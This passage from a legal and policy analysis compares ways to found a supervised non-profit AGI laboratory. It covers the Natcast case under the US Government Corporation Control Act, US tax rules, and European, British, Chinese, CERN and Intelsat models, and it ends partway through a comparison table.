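A department breaks the Control Act only if it established or acquired the corporation, the corporation acts as an agency, and no statute specifically authorises the corporation. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in its opinion of 2 September 2025 that Natcast's case met all three conditions.

For authorisation, Commerce had relied on the consortium clause and on its general power to enter into contracts, grants and "other transactions". The Office answered that Congress had required specific authorisation so that agencies would not interpret broad language as a power to create corporations. The Office had told the National Endowment for the Arts in 1995 that a general power to accept gifts did not allow it to create a separate fundraising body. The Office also noted that elsewhere in the CHIPS Act, Congress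 expressly directed the Secretary of Energy to establish a non-profit, the Foundation for Energy Security and Innovation, but gave the Secretary of Commerce no such instruction.

This is the strongest part of the opinion. A consortium does not have to be a corporation, so Commerce could have obeyed the CHIPS Act by signing a contract with companies and universities or by running the centre itself.

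Next, the Office asked whether Commerce had established Natcast. Commerce had not acquired it, since acquiring a corporation means owning part of it or having legal control. Establishing one means bringing it into existence, whoever controls it afterwards. The Office looked at three factors:

- whether the founders had any direct or indirect association with the agency
- how far the agency supported or encouraged the founding, although informal encouragement alone is usually not enough
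- how much input the agency had into the corporation, including its founding documents.

In 2000 the Office had cleared an agreement under which NASA would share in a company's earnings from high-definition television images. Private investors with no connection to NASA had formed that company without the agency's encouragement and written its bylaws without the agency's input. By contrast, Commerce had appointed the people who chose Natcast's trustees, one trustee had been a senior official, and Natcast's bylaws came largely from the guidebook.

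Commerce said in 2023 that the selection committee and the trustees would act independently. The Office replied that people can use their own professional judgement and still be acting for whoever gave them the task. Congress's auditors had similarly concluded in 1998 that an agency could not avoid the Control Act by directing another organisation to do the incorporating.

Finally, the Office considered whether Natcast acted as an agency, which depends on who created it, what it does, who pays for it and how much the government controls it. Commerce had created Natcast to do a job that Congress had given Commerce. NASA's partner, by contrast, had a business of its own. When the trustees incorporated Natcast, all its funding was federal.

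Control was the only factor in doubt. Commerce could approve or reject some projects and reviewed the annual financial plan, but the Office saw no evidence that Commerce appointed the trustees or dictated policy. The Office decided that the other factors outweighed this one, and added that weak control can even count against an arrangement, because Congress in 1945 had worried about corporations spending federal money without oversight.

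### How well the opinion stands up

Before or during Natcast's formation, the Office had told Commerce informally that the plan complied with the Control Act, but warned that the question was close and the legal risk large. That advice relied on a 2006 opinion about a trade settlement with Canada over softwood lumber, under which the US Trade Representative was to identify a group of private citizens who would choose the directors of a foundation. The Office thought then that this probably did not amount to establishing the foundation. In 2025 it withdrew both the informal advice and the relevant passages of the 2006 opinion.

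It could have reached the same result without withdrawing the earlier passages, by distinguishing the lumber case, which, as it describes the case, involved nothing like a 249-page guidebook or a trustee from the agency's own staff. The withdrawal left future departments unsure whether they may even choose the people who choose the founders.

The executive branch normally follows the Office's opinions, but courts do not have to. A judge might accept most of the reasoning and still object to how the opinion treats control, since strong control counts against a corporation and weak control may too. The opinion also uses Commerce's part in founding Natcast twice, as evidence that Commerce established Natcast and as evidence that Natcast acted as an agency.

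The Office took many of its facts from Commerce, which wanted to end the relationship. It gave little weight to the harm that reversing its advice would cause, reasoning that only Natcast appeared to have relied on that advice. But GAO reports that NY Creates, a non-profit to which Natcast had promised $825 million for a laboratory in Albany, had already hired employees and acquired equipment. GAO also reports that Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out, but not the $64.1 million. If the $64.1 million was less than half of the total, Commerce paid out more than $128 million, compared with the $50 million stated in the opinion. The two figures may cover different agreements or dates.

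The opinion also does not fully support Lutnick's use of it. The Office wrote only that an illegal founding could, in some circumstances, affect the validity of Natcast's contracts, but Lutnick treated every contract as void. A judge might have questioned that conclusion, especially since Commerce itself had caused the illegality, but Mui reported that September that Natcast had given up without a legal fight. Arizona's attorney general was considering a challenge at the time, because the state stood to lose a laboratory worth more than $1 billion. Companies kept quiet for fear of losing other chip subsidies.

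Natcast (2025) replied publicly in a letter to members, which described Commerce's weekly, monthly and quarterly reviews, Commerce's approval of the operating budget, and the 119 milestones and deliverables Natcast had submitted. The letter was a good answer to Lutnick's complaint that nobody held Natcast accountable, but it did not address the legal question. Describing such close supervision also weakened Natcast's position under the Control Act, because it made Natcast look more like an agency.

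Other organisations that lost federal money have sued. The Gateway Development Commission, which is overseeing a rail tunnel between New Jersey and New York, sued in the Court of Federal Claims in February 2026 over more than $205 million in withheld payments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Gateway Development Commission v. United States*. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Unlawfully Axed $400 Million Clean Energy Grant, Group Says* (2026) reports that a Native American finance group also sued in May over a cancelled $400 million grant. Both plaintiffs claim that the government broke a valid agreement, but Natcast would first have had to show that it had a valid agreement.

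A former official told Mui that the administration could have ended the arrangement less aggressively. Under the consortium agreement, the Commerce and Defense secretaries could jointly terminate the centre, and Commerce could replace an operator that failed to perform. Either step would have required following procedures, and replacing Natcast would also have required evidence that it had failed. Lutnick avoided both requirements by arguing that Natcast should never have existed. Founders who rely on a generous contract with one administration face the same danger if a later administration can challenge the body's founding.

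### Too much control or too little

Even if the body is founded carefully, it is unclear how much control the department should have afterwards. The Office of Legal Counsel raised this question in footnote 7 of its opinion but declined to resolve it. Commerce might have had a separate problem under the Control Act if it kept significant control over Natcast, and if it did not, it might have handed public power to a private body, which the Constitution restricts. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that members of both the Biden and Trump administrations thought the department had too little control, while a former board member complained that it could veto every programme.

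A private organisation may advise a federal agency or do its administrative work, but the agency must keep the final decision. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. Telecommunications companies must contribute to the fund, and a private non-profit estimates how much money it will need. The Supreme Court found no unlawful delegation, because the Federal Communications Commission was in control "in every way that matters" to the constitutional question. The commission appoints the non-profit's board, forbids the non-profit to make policy and requires it to follow the commission's instructions.

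If the department supervising the example consortium copied these safeguards, it would avoid the constitutional problem but make the consortium look much more like an agency. The founders can avoid both problems by giving the consortium no public power. Training an AI model is not a public power, since companies do it without permission, so the department delegates nothing when it lets the consortium's researchers work without its direction. It would delegate public power if it let the consortium decide which other developers may train large models or set binding standards for them. Handing out federal grants, as Natcast did, is also risky. The department should keep all of these tasks for itself.

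Supervision under a general licensing law should be less likely than supervision under a contract to make the consortium look like a government agency. Federal examiners have great power over banks, but that does not make banks agencies. If examiners inspected every frontier developer, their power over the consortium would be weak evidence that it was an agency. Conditions that applied only to the consortium would be harder to explain as ordinary regulation.

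Congress can remove the problem under the Control Act by authorising the corporation, but a corporation that Congress creates may count as part of the government. In the leading case, from the 1990s, the artist Michael Lebron sued Amtrak, the passenger railway, for refusing to display his political advertisement in New York's Pennsylvania Station. Amtrak responded that Congress had declared, in the statute creating the company, that it was not a government agency.

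The Supreme Court ruled against Amtrak in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), holding that a corporation is part of the government for free speech purposes if the government creates it by special law to further governmental objectives and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), freight railways complained that Congress had let Amtrak, which they considered a private competitor, help write performance standards that affected them. The Court held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose too, because the practical reality mattered more than the label in the statute.

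If Congress created the example consortium to develop AGI in the national interest and gave the government permanent authority to appoint five of the nine directors, the consortium would meet all three conditions in *Lebron*. Researchers could then bring free-speech claims against it as they could against a government department, and its directors might have to be appointed in the ways the Constitution prescribes for federal officers. If the government appointed only four directors, the consortium would fall outside the rule in *Lebron*, although a court could still look at who really made the decisions. Founders who want an independent body therefore have reason to resist a fifth government seat, even if the statute describes the consortium as private.

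### The example consortium, founded twice

In the first version, the department announces that it wants a non-profit to develop AGI. It appoints a panel to pick the nine directors and sends the directors draft bylaws, much as Commerce did. In the second, the four developers and three universities incorporate on their own initiative, write their own bylaws and two years later win a research contract in an open competition. In both versions, the body ends up with the same supervisor and a budget of $20 billion a year, half of it public, but without authorisation from Congress.

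| Test | Department chooses founders and drafts bylaws | Members act unprompted and later win a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Specific authorisation | None | None |
| Founders' association with the department | Strong, through the panel | None, if no founder has worked on the programme as an official |
| Support or encouragement | Heavy: a panel, legal help and promised money | None before incorporation |
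| Input into the corporation | Heavy: the department drafts the bylaws | None |
| Created by the government? | Yes | No |
| Purpose and functions | The department's programme, with some benefit to members | The members' own research, plus contract work |
| Source of money | $10 billion a year public, $10 billion from members | The same |
| Government control | The supervisor approves major steps | The same |
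| Likely result under the Control Act | Breach | No breach |

In the first version, the department clearly establishes the body. The body less clearly acts as an agency than Natcast did, because its members pay half the costs and want the results for themselves. A lawyer could defend the arrangement on that ground. But the public half alone would be $10 billion a year, more than Natcast was to receive in ten years, and a later administration could stop paying it on the basis of a single unfavourable legal opinion.

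In the second version the department does not establish the consortium, so the Control Act would apply only if the department later acquired it. The department could not buy shares, because a non-stock corporation has none. But if it demanded five of the nine board seats as a condition of the contract, it would probably gain legal control, which the Office of Legal Counsel treats as a form of acquisition. The department could then be violating the Control Act, even though the members had founded the consortium lawfully.

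Real cases will probably fall between the two. An official who gives a speech welcoming a non-profit consortium is probably offering only informal encouragement, but a department that reserves the contract for a new non-profit, recommends directors and pays for the lawyers is close to repeating Natcast's founding. The department would be safer publishing the research requirements, opening the competition to any qualified organisation and letting applicants choose their own legal form. Founders should also avoid recruiting anyone who planned the programme in government, however useful that person's knowledge would be.

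If the developers founded the consortium unprompted, they would have to fund its full budget until it won its contract, or run a smaller laboratory. With a budget of $20 billion a year, each of the four developers would pay $5 billion a year instead of $2.5 billion, or $10 billion over the two years. They would also have no assurance of winning the contract. If officials privately promised it to reassure them, the founding would no longer be unprompted.

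### Three lawful routes

Congress can authorise the body in a single sentence, as it has often done for other non-profit corporations. It directed the Secretary of Agriculture to establish the Foundation for Food and Agriculture Research as a non-profit corporation, and used similar language for the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health and the United States Foundation for International Conservation. It also permitted, but did not require, the Secretary of the Air Force to establish a corporation to support athletics at the Air Force Academy. An AGI statute would need more detail on supervision and appointments, but a clear authorising sentence would answer the objection that ended Natcast.

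Alternatively, the department can hire an existing non-profit, as American agencies have long done to run their research centres. The department then does not have to found anything, and it can choose an operator whose record it can check. A suitable operator for AGI would be hard to find, however, because an existing non-profit would probably have to admit the frontier developers as members and rewrite its bylaws. If the department dictated those changes, it would again be shaping the corporation, and a critic could argue that it had taken legal control.

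A sponsor can also turn against an operator that it hired lawfully. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a non-profit consortium of 129 universities, manages the National Center for Atmospheric Research for the National Science Foundation. In March 2026, UCAR announced that it was suing the foundation and other federal agencies (UCAR, 2026). According to Smart Cities Dive, it accuses them of unlawfully retaliating against it by restructuring the centre and wants a court to stop them. UCAR may lose, but its position is stronger than Natcast's was because the dispute is about how the agencies behaved, not whether they were allowed to create UCAR.

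The third route is private formation, as in the second version of the example.

| Route | Speed | Government control at the founding | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute that creates or authorises the body | Slow, because Congress has to act first | As much as Congress grants | The body may count as part of the government |
| Contract with an existing non-profit | Faster, if a suitable body exists and the department has money | Limited to the choice of operator and contract terms | The sponsor ends or rewrites the contract |
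| Private formation, followed by a contract | Days to incorporate, perhaps years to win public money | None | Officials become involved too early, or take control later |

Working around Congress saved Natcast little time. The department had its money from August 2022 but did not sign the main agreement until January 2025, 29 months later, and cancelled it seven months after that. Officials had been very careful about the law during that time, and one told Mui that the Biden administration had, if anything, followed it too closely.

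Founders could combine private formation with a statute. The members would incorporate on their own and begin with their own money, then ask Congress to designate the consortium by name before it accepted large public sums or any public duties. The Office of Legal Counsel notes that Congress has occasionally designated an existing corporation to act for an agency. If Congress refused, the members would still have a lawful laboratory, which they would not have if they had waited for a statute before founding one.

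### Incorporation and tax exemption

Incorporation is simple. The founders file a certificate in Delaware that gives the corporation's name, purpose and registered agent in the state, and provides that it will issue no stock. The directors then adopt bylaws and appoint officers. The example consortium's certificate would also contain the ban on distributing profits to members. The next steps in Natcast's guidebook for its trustees were to obtain a taxpayer number and apply for tax exemption under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which covers charitable, educational and scientific organisations.

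An organisation qualifies only if it is set up and run for exempt purposes. It may not pass its earnings to insiders or take part in election campaigns, and it may do only limited lobbying. If it closes, its remaining assets must go to another exempt purpose or to a government. It may benefit private companies only incidentally. The consortium could hardly meet this condition if it gave its four corporate members each new model six months before anyone else.

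Secrecy would be harder to reconcile with the consortium's status as a scientific organisation, which would require it to do research in the public interest. Under Treasury regulations, it could meet this requirement by making its results available to the public without favouritism or by working for the government. An organisation fails the test if it works only for commercial companies that created it, or if it keeps control of more than an insubstantial part of its patents, copyrights, processes or formulae and does not make them available to the public. A laboratory that kept the weights of its best models secret for safety could easily fail on the second ground. The regulations do not mention model weights, so the founders would need a ruling from the tax authorities or a clause in their statute.

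The consortium might also lose the more favourable status of a public charity. A charity usually keeps this status by receiving at least a third of its support from governments and the general public. Government grants count in full, so $10 billion in grants out of $20 billion in total support would be enough. If the government's $10 billion came as payment for contract research, much of it might not count. Without public money, each developer's contribution would count only up to 2% of total support, so all four together would count for at most 8%.

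The consortium would then probably become a private foundation, and the tax code forbids most business dealings between a private foundation and its large donors. The four developers could lend the consortium computing power for free but could not charge for it, even at a fair price. This would be a serious restriction, because the consortium's members own many of the country's largest data centres.

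The founders do not have to seek tax exemption. A non-stock corporation whose charter forbids distributions is a non-profit in the sense used here even if it pays tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, a taxable surplus of $1 billion would cost the example consortium $210 million, about 1% of its annual budget. If the tax authorities insisted on releasing weights that the researchers considered dangerous, the founders should give up the exemption and pay the tax.

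## Legal forms in Europe, Britain and China, and by treaty

Founders outside the United States can usually ask a government to help from the start. European, British and Chinese law all let public authorities found research bodies openly, which makes it harder for a later minister to declare such a body void, as Lutnick did with Natcast. Independence is the greater problem there, because the governments that create these bodies usually keep seats on their boards. Treaty organisations, by contrast, have legal immunities that can leave nobody able to supervise them.

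### The Joint Undertaking

A Joint Undertaking is a body with its own legal personality that the EU sets up to run a research programme, often with companies as partners. The European Commission drafts a regulation, and the Council, where national ministers sit, adopts it under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Parliament only gives an opinion. EuroHPC, which buys and runs public supercomputers, is the existing example closest to AI. The EU and the participating countries hold the votes on its governing board, while its industrial members advise.

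*Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 blueprint from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, recommends this form for a European laboratory working on trustworthy general-purpose AI. In-house teams would do the sensitive work, and programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside researchers for the rest. The member countries would control the laboratory through a board of representatives, and two expert boards would advise them on its mission and the release of its systems. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be founding members alongside the EU countries. Countries that joined later could become partial members with access only to less sensitive work. If a member passed on technology without permission, the other members could suspend or expel it.

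The Centre derives seven legal requirements from this design:

- freedom to hire and pay top researchers
- money from the EU, member countries and companies
- commercial applications as well as research
- a way of sharing the benefits among those who contributed
- public control
- full membership for like-minded countries outside the EU
- a quick start.

It asked The Good Lobby, a non-profit group, to compare six existing models against this list. A treaty organisation like the original CERN would take too long to set up. The European Research Council, which awards grants to scientists, cannot act as a legal entity or do joint research with companies. The blueprint gives no specific reason for passing over the European Research Infrastructure Consortium or imec, a Belgian non-profit that does chip research with industry. The lack of explanation is unfortunate because imec is the only one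 of the six that the comparison classes as a national non-profit.

The Centre's main evidence for speed is that EuroHPC became operational ten months after the Commission proposed it. This figure is generous, because Commission officials ran EuroHPC at first, and it gained control of its own budget only in September 2020, 32 months after the proposal.

Hiring has been a weakness too. The Centre cites the EU's auditors, who found that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 more people in 2023, for a total of 36. EuroHPC blamed its small administrative staff and the scarcity of specialists. The Centre thinks EuroHPC accepted restrictive hiring conditions voluntarily, and that a new Joint Undertaking could therefore avoid them. But the regulations that founded the existing Joint Undertakings apply the EU's staff rules to their employees, and their purchasing follows financial rules modelled on the EU's.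 Researchers could earn more only if the ministers wrote an exception into the new regulation.

A Joint Undertaking is also not automatically a non-profit. The Centre counts it as an advantage that the governing board may distribute profits to the members, which a non-profit cannot do. A Joint Undertaking normally has an end date (2033 for EuroHPC), and when it closes, any surplus goes to the members in proportion to what they paid. Founders who wanted a non-profit would have to forbid both kinds of payment in the regulation.

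Supervision would be awkward because the Commission would vote on the board while its AI Office enforced the EU's AI Act against the same laboratory. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, so a Joint Undertaking could train a very dangerous model and have no obligations to the AI Office under the Act as long as it kept the model in the laboratory. The regulation setting up the Joint Undertaking would need to give a body with no seat on the board the power to inspect training runs.

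### What the EU has set up so far

The EU has put its money mainly into computing centres. EuroHPC's "AI factories" give start-ups and universities access to supercomputers, but the Centre calculated in early 2025 that €400 million, the cap on computing investment in each, would buy only about 5,000 of Nvidia's newest chips at the time. OpenAI and other companies were building clusters of more than 100,000. The planned "gigafactories" are larger, but public and private investors will share the costs, and the EU will probably control only the capacity that public money pays for.

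The research side is much smaller. In 2025 the Commission announced RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations urged the Commission to make RAISE an independent body, perhaps a Joint Undertaking, with a central laboratory, competitive pay and priority access to the public share of the gigafactories. The researchers could start work on rented computers before the gigafactories opened.

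In November 2025 the Commission launched a looser arrangement called RAISE, a pilot "virtual institute" with about €107 million from the EU's research programme. It coordinates funding, data and computing power for scientists who remain employed elsewhere. Its funding is about 0.3% of what a CERN for AI might need, since the Centre estimates that one would cost up to €35 billion over its first three years. RAISE also has no laboratory in which to keep a model secret or stop a training run, so founders can learn little from it about how a European AGI developer would work.

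### Research infrastructures and state-owned non-profits

The European Research Infrastructure Consortium (ERIC) is a legal form that the EU introduced in 2009 for shared scientific facilities. At least three countries, including one EU member, must apply to the Commission, which grants the status by formal decision. Only states and intergovernmental organisations can be members, and EU and associated countries must hold most of the votes. An ERIC hires under local employment law, pays no value-added tax on most purchases and may write its own procurement rules. The Commission's review usually takes less time than the earlier negotiations, in which the countries agree on the site, the statutes and each country's share of the cost.

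An ERIC must operate its facility on a non-economic basis, with only limited commercial activity. It reports to the Commission every year, and the Commission can withdraw its status for a serious breach. Its statutes specify who receives its assets if it closes. These rules make it fairly close to a supervised non-profit, but two others would probably exclude an AGI consortium. Companies cannot be members, so the four frontier developers in the example could only be suppliers or donors. An ERIC must also give European researchers effective access to its facility, which works for a telescope but would make it harder to protect model weights from foreign spies.

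European XFEL, which operates an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a non-profit limited company under German law with shareholders from several countries. Those countries' governments signed a convention in 2009 after several years of negotiation, and most named a research organisation to hold shares on their behalf. The shareholders govern the company through a council. Because it is an ordinary employer under German law, it could in principle pay whatever the shareholders approved, but it offers conditions similar to those in the public service. It has to put large purchases out to public tender.

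German tax law protects the non-profit purpose quite well. If such a company closes, the shareholders may take back at most the capital they paid in and the value of any property they contributed. The rest must go to another public-benefit purpose. The authorities can also inspect the company under ordinary law, which they could not do with a treaty organisation that had immunity.

The shareholders are harder to remove. European XFEL's German shareholder holds over half the shares and its Russian one about 27%. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the company suspended its cooperation with Russian institutions, but the Russian shareholder kept its stake. German law requires three-quarters of the votes to amend a company's articles or dissolve it, unless the articles say otherwise, so a shareholder with more than a quarter can block either. Founders of an AGI company would need an expulsion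 clause from the start, because a hostile shareholder with 27% would not vote for one later.

### The British charitable company

A British founder could set up a company limited by guarantee and register it as a charity. The company has no shares, and its members promise to pay a small sum, often £1, if it fails. Its directors act as charity trustees and are normally unpaid. Registering the company takes days, but the Charity Commission may take weeks or months to decide whether its purposes are charitable. Britain has no equivalent of the American Control Act, so ministers can take part in founding a company, although they need approval within government for a new public body.

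Different kinds of organisation can set up a charitable company together, as a public research council, two charities and three universities did with the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory in London. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, is also a charitable company, and its dispute with ministers shows how much a funder can demand of one.

Pay is flexible as long as the trustees can show that a salary serves the charity. Procurement rules depend on the source of the money, because British law treats an organisation as a public authority if it is wholly or mainly publicly funded. With exactly half its funding from public sources, the example consortium would fall just outside this definition, but any larger public share would bring it within the rules. It would also be a public authority if the government appointed most of its trustees.

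The Charity Commission can open an inquiry, freeze a charity's assets and remove trustees for misconduct, but statute forbids it to run the charity itself. This is close to the bank-style supervision in the proposal. But the Commission's job is to protect charitable money, and it has no expertise in judging whether a training run is dangerous, so the consortium would need a second supervisor for that.

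Secrecy would cause the same difficulty as in America. In *McGovern v Attorney-General* (1982), an English judge held that research is charitable only if it benefits the public and the researchers intend to share what they learn. A laboratory could probably meet this test by publishing its safety methods and scientific findings while keeping its model weights secret, but no court has considered such a case. If the charity closed, its assets would have to go to similar charitable purposes.

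### State-backed institutes in China

China already has non-profit institutes that do advanced AI research with government backing. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with support from the science ministry and the Beijing city government, and its partners included universities and companies such as Baidu and Xiaomi. In 2021 it released Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu, who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. BIGAI's declared purpose is general intelligence, which is unusual for a non-profit.

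Both belong to a Chinese policy category called "new-type research and development institutions". The science ministry's 2019 guidelines let such an institute take any of three legal forms. It can register as a company, a public institution (founded by state bodies with state assets) or a social service institution (founded by enterprises, social groups or individuals with non-state assets). In each case the guidelines call for a board or council to take the main decisions, a director to run the institute, market-based hiring and pay, and a Communist Party organisation.

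The social service institution most resembles the example consortium. Under regulations of 1998, it has two overseers. A supervising unit, normally the city's science and technology commission for a research institute in Beijing, must approve the founding and any later change to the charter. The civil affairs authority then has 60 days to decide on registration. Both review the institute every year. The founders may not take profits, and China's Civil Code requires the remaining assets of a public-interest non-profit to go to a similar purpose when it closes. Social service institutions generally have more freedom in purchasing than public institutions, which must follow government procurement law when they spend public money.

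The institute meets two of the proposal's conditions, since it is non-profit and the government supervises it. Its independence is doubtful, because the supervising unit can block changes to the charter, the Party has an organisation inside the institute, and public authorities provide much of the money for this sort of research. Foreign governments do not treat the institutes as independent either. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organisations. China might treat an American consortium under close federal supervision the same way, whatever its charter said.

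### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, by a convention that came into force in 1954, about three years after serious negotiations began. Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's council, usually one official and one scientist, but has only one vote. The council decides most questions by simple majority, although it tries to reach consensus. Admitting a new member requires a unanimous vote. The council also appoints the director-general, usually for five years, to run the laboratory.

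CERN's members contribute over a billion Swiss francs a year in total, each paying according to its national income. In 2022 Germany paid 20.3% of the contributions, Britain 14.2% and France 13.4%. Together they paid almost half but had only three of the 23 votes, or 13%. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, adds that some states pay out of their foreign policy budgets, which are less exposed to cuts than science budgets, and that members contribute without any guarantee of getting contracts in return. Several members closed their national physics laboratories and moved the staff and money to CERN.

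CERN writes its own staff and procurement rules and buys mostly from firms in its member states. Its immunities protect it from lawsuits in national courts, and the Swiss and French authorities may not enter its buildings without permission. Employees take disputes to a tribunal of the International Labour Organization. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a country that joins is committed for at least seven years. The members can dissolve CERN by agreement and would then share any surplus in proportion to their contributions, but no private owner could profit.

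CERN mostly supervises itself. After a serious accident, its director-general has three working days to classify the event and then appoints the investigators, who report within ten days. When people worried that the Large Hadron Collider might produce black holes that would destroy the Earth, CERN commissioned physicists to study the risk. They found no danger in 2003 or 2008, and independent studies agreed. Physicists could settle that question with known theory and observations of cosmic rays. No comparable theory exists for the behaviour of a system more capable than its designers, so AGI researchers with CERN's immunities would be judging a much less certain risk without an outside inspector.

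States can waive some of the immunity in advance. In 2010 CERN and the French and Swiss authorities agreed to oversee CERN's radiation protection jointly. An AGI treaty could similarly name an inspector and grant it access to the data centres, but the founding states would have to agree on which inspector to name.

### Whether CERN's conditions carry over to AI

Frazier, a law professor, doubts that anyone can copy CERN for AI. His subject is an international body for studying AI risks. Such a body would be easier to agree on than a joint AGI developer, so his objections apply even more strongly to a joint developer.

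CERN's founders were neighbours with similar values, and they acted soon after the Second World War, when governments were unusually willing to build international institutions. CERN's convention limits it to pure research and excludes military work, so members had little reason to fear that another country would profit at their expense. AI research has obvious military and commercial uses, and countries would disagree even about what the joint laboratory should study.

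Frazier also thinks governments would hold back the resources a laboratory needs. South Korea, France and the United States each want to lead in AI. Even allies find it hard to share sensitive work, and he cites American rules that keep Japanese nationals out of sensitive government research. CERN's members gave up their own laboratories, but a government that considers AI essential to its security would be reluctant to do the same.

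Frazier's alternative is an organisation like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews existing research and publishes reports that its 195 member governments can accept. This would be much cheaper, but it would not build anything, so it could not replace an AGI developer. Frazier does not favour a national laboratory either. He argues that Congress would demand economic results from an American one, and points to the Superconducting Super Collider, a physics project that lost support in the House of Representatives in 1992 while CERN was planning a similar machine at nearly one-eighth of the cost.

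Some defenders of joint development answer that the right comparison is Intelsat, not CERN. Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites, and MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) discuss it in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Satellites were commercially valuable and the United States had a large technical lead, but it still chose to work with other countries. On this account, it cooperated because satellites were strategically important: it wanted to beat the Soviet Union in the contest for influence in developing countries, and a system it had imposed alone would have helped less.

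This is a good answer to Frazier's worry that the commercial and strategic value of AI would make countries reluctant to cooperate. It is less convincing about sharing dangerous capabilities. Intelsat's members could share a telephone network without sharing their military satellites, because armed forces had separate systems. An AGI that could run a telephone company could probably also plan a cyberattack, and its owners could not share the first ability without the second. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that AGI has higher stakes and more important military uses. They think the comparison still holds, partly because the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites.

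Intelsat also failed to bring the main rivals together, and the Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Goldstein and Salib (2025) go further in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, arguing that both countries would do best by jointly backing the world's leading AI laboratory. Frazier's evidence from Japan is a serious problem for this proposal, because rules that keep out a close ally's researchers would be very unlikely to let in Chinese ones.

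### Intelsat and Comsat

In 1962 the US Congress created Comsat, a private company with the public task of setting up a global satellite system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers and the general public each owned half of the shares and had six seats on the board, and the President appointed the other three directors. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements that formed Intelsat, with Comsat as its manager.

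Intelsat was then a consortium without legal personality. A document of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives explains that it could act only through one of its members, Comsat. According to the *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), each member held the rights and obligations under contracts signed on Intelsat's behalf, in proportion to its quota. This was tolerable for renting out satellite capacity, but members of an AGI consortium organized the same way might each owe a share of the damages if one of its models attacked a hospital.

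Votes depended on expected use of the system, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1% and say it could not fall below 50.5%, because new members could receive at most 17% of the votes and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. But 83% of 60.1% is only 49.9%. The initial American share was probably closer to 61%, which would give a minimum of 50.6%.

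The most important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. After 60 days without agreement, the additional votes required fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay those decisions but not block them if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States. In practice the members took most decisions unanimously.

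The interim agreements let Intelsat start quickly. It put its first satellite in orbit in 1965 and had worldwide coverage by 1969. In exchange, the United States had promised to renegotiate. The new talks lasted from 1969 to 1971, and the final treaty came into force in February 1973. It capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from Comsat to Intelsat by the end of the 1970s.

The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) gave Intelsat legal personality, so it could own satellites, sign contracts and go to court. Each state signed the treaty and either signed a separate operating agreement or named a public or private telecommunications body to do so. This is a useful precedent for bringing companies into a treaty organisation, because the states could settle policy while the companies invested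 and took part in running the system. Each investor's share depended on how much it used the system, and investors got their capital back with compensation. All users paid the same rates for a given service.

Intelsat was therefore not a non-profit, and it had no government supervisor independent of its members. The members privatised it in 2001. They had always run it commercially, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables were competing with it, and with the Cold War over, governments that had joined for strategic reasons had little reason to stay.

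The choice between CERN's and Intelsat's voting rules would greatly affect the example consortium. Suppose the government joined the seven founders as an eighth member. If votes followed money, as at Intelsat, the government would have 50%, each developer 12.5% and the universities nothing, so the government could block any decision. With one vote per member, as at CERN, the government would have 12.5% and the four developers together 50%, enough for the developers to block any decision. Under either rule, the government would be voting on decisions it was meant to supervise.

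### Other designs for a joint laboratory

People use "CERN for AI" to describe several different institutions. Chatham House suggests that such an institution could give researchers access to leading companies' systems to compare their safety and biases, which would not require it to build AGI. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposed an institute where like-minded countries would pool resources for research. Public AI (2025) describes an "Airbus for AI", a frontier laboratory that middle powers and companies would build together, and Forethought wants an American-led "Intelsat for AGI". Only the last two would clearly compete with the present frontier developers, and neither is named after a non-profit.

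*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, pays more attention to containment. It compares a joint laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project" and models the joint laboratory's governance on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens. The design includes measures to protect sensitive research from theft and leaks, and contingency plans for recognising and responding to global security threats from advanced AI.

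This model fits the proposal better than CERN does in one respect, because someone outside the laboratory decides whether its work may continue. High-containment laboratories normally work under national rules. In the United States, federal inspectors visit those that hold the most dangerous agents and can suspend their registration.

The comparison is weaker on timing. A virologist usually knows which virus they will handle and chooses precautions before starting work, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Developers would therefore have to apply the strictest precautions to every large training run or risk discovering too late that they had needed them.

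### How the forms compare

A founder who wants all three properties should look first at the non-profit company, in its British or German version, because it can admit companies, lock its assets and remain subject to national inspectors. Joint Undertakings and treaty organisations are better at raising money from several governments, but those governments then govern the laboratory.

| Form | Who creates it | Who governs it | Pay and purchasing | Time to set up | Assets if it closes | Non-profit, independent and supervised at once? |
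|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
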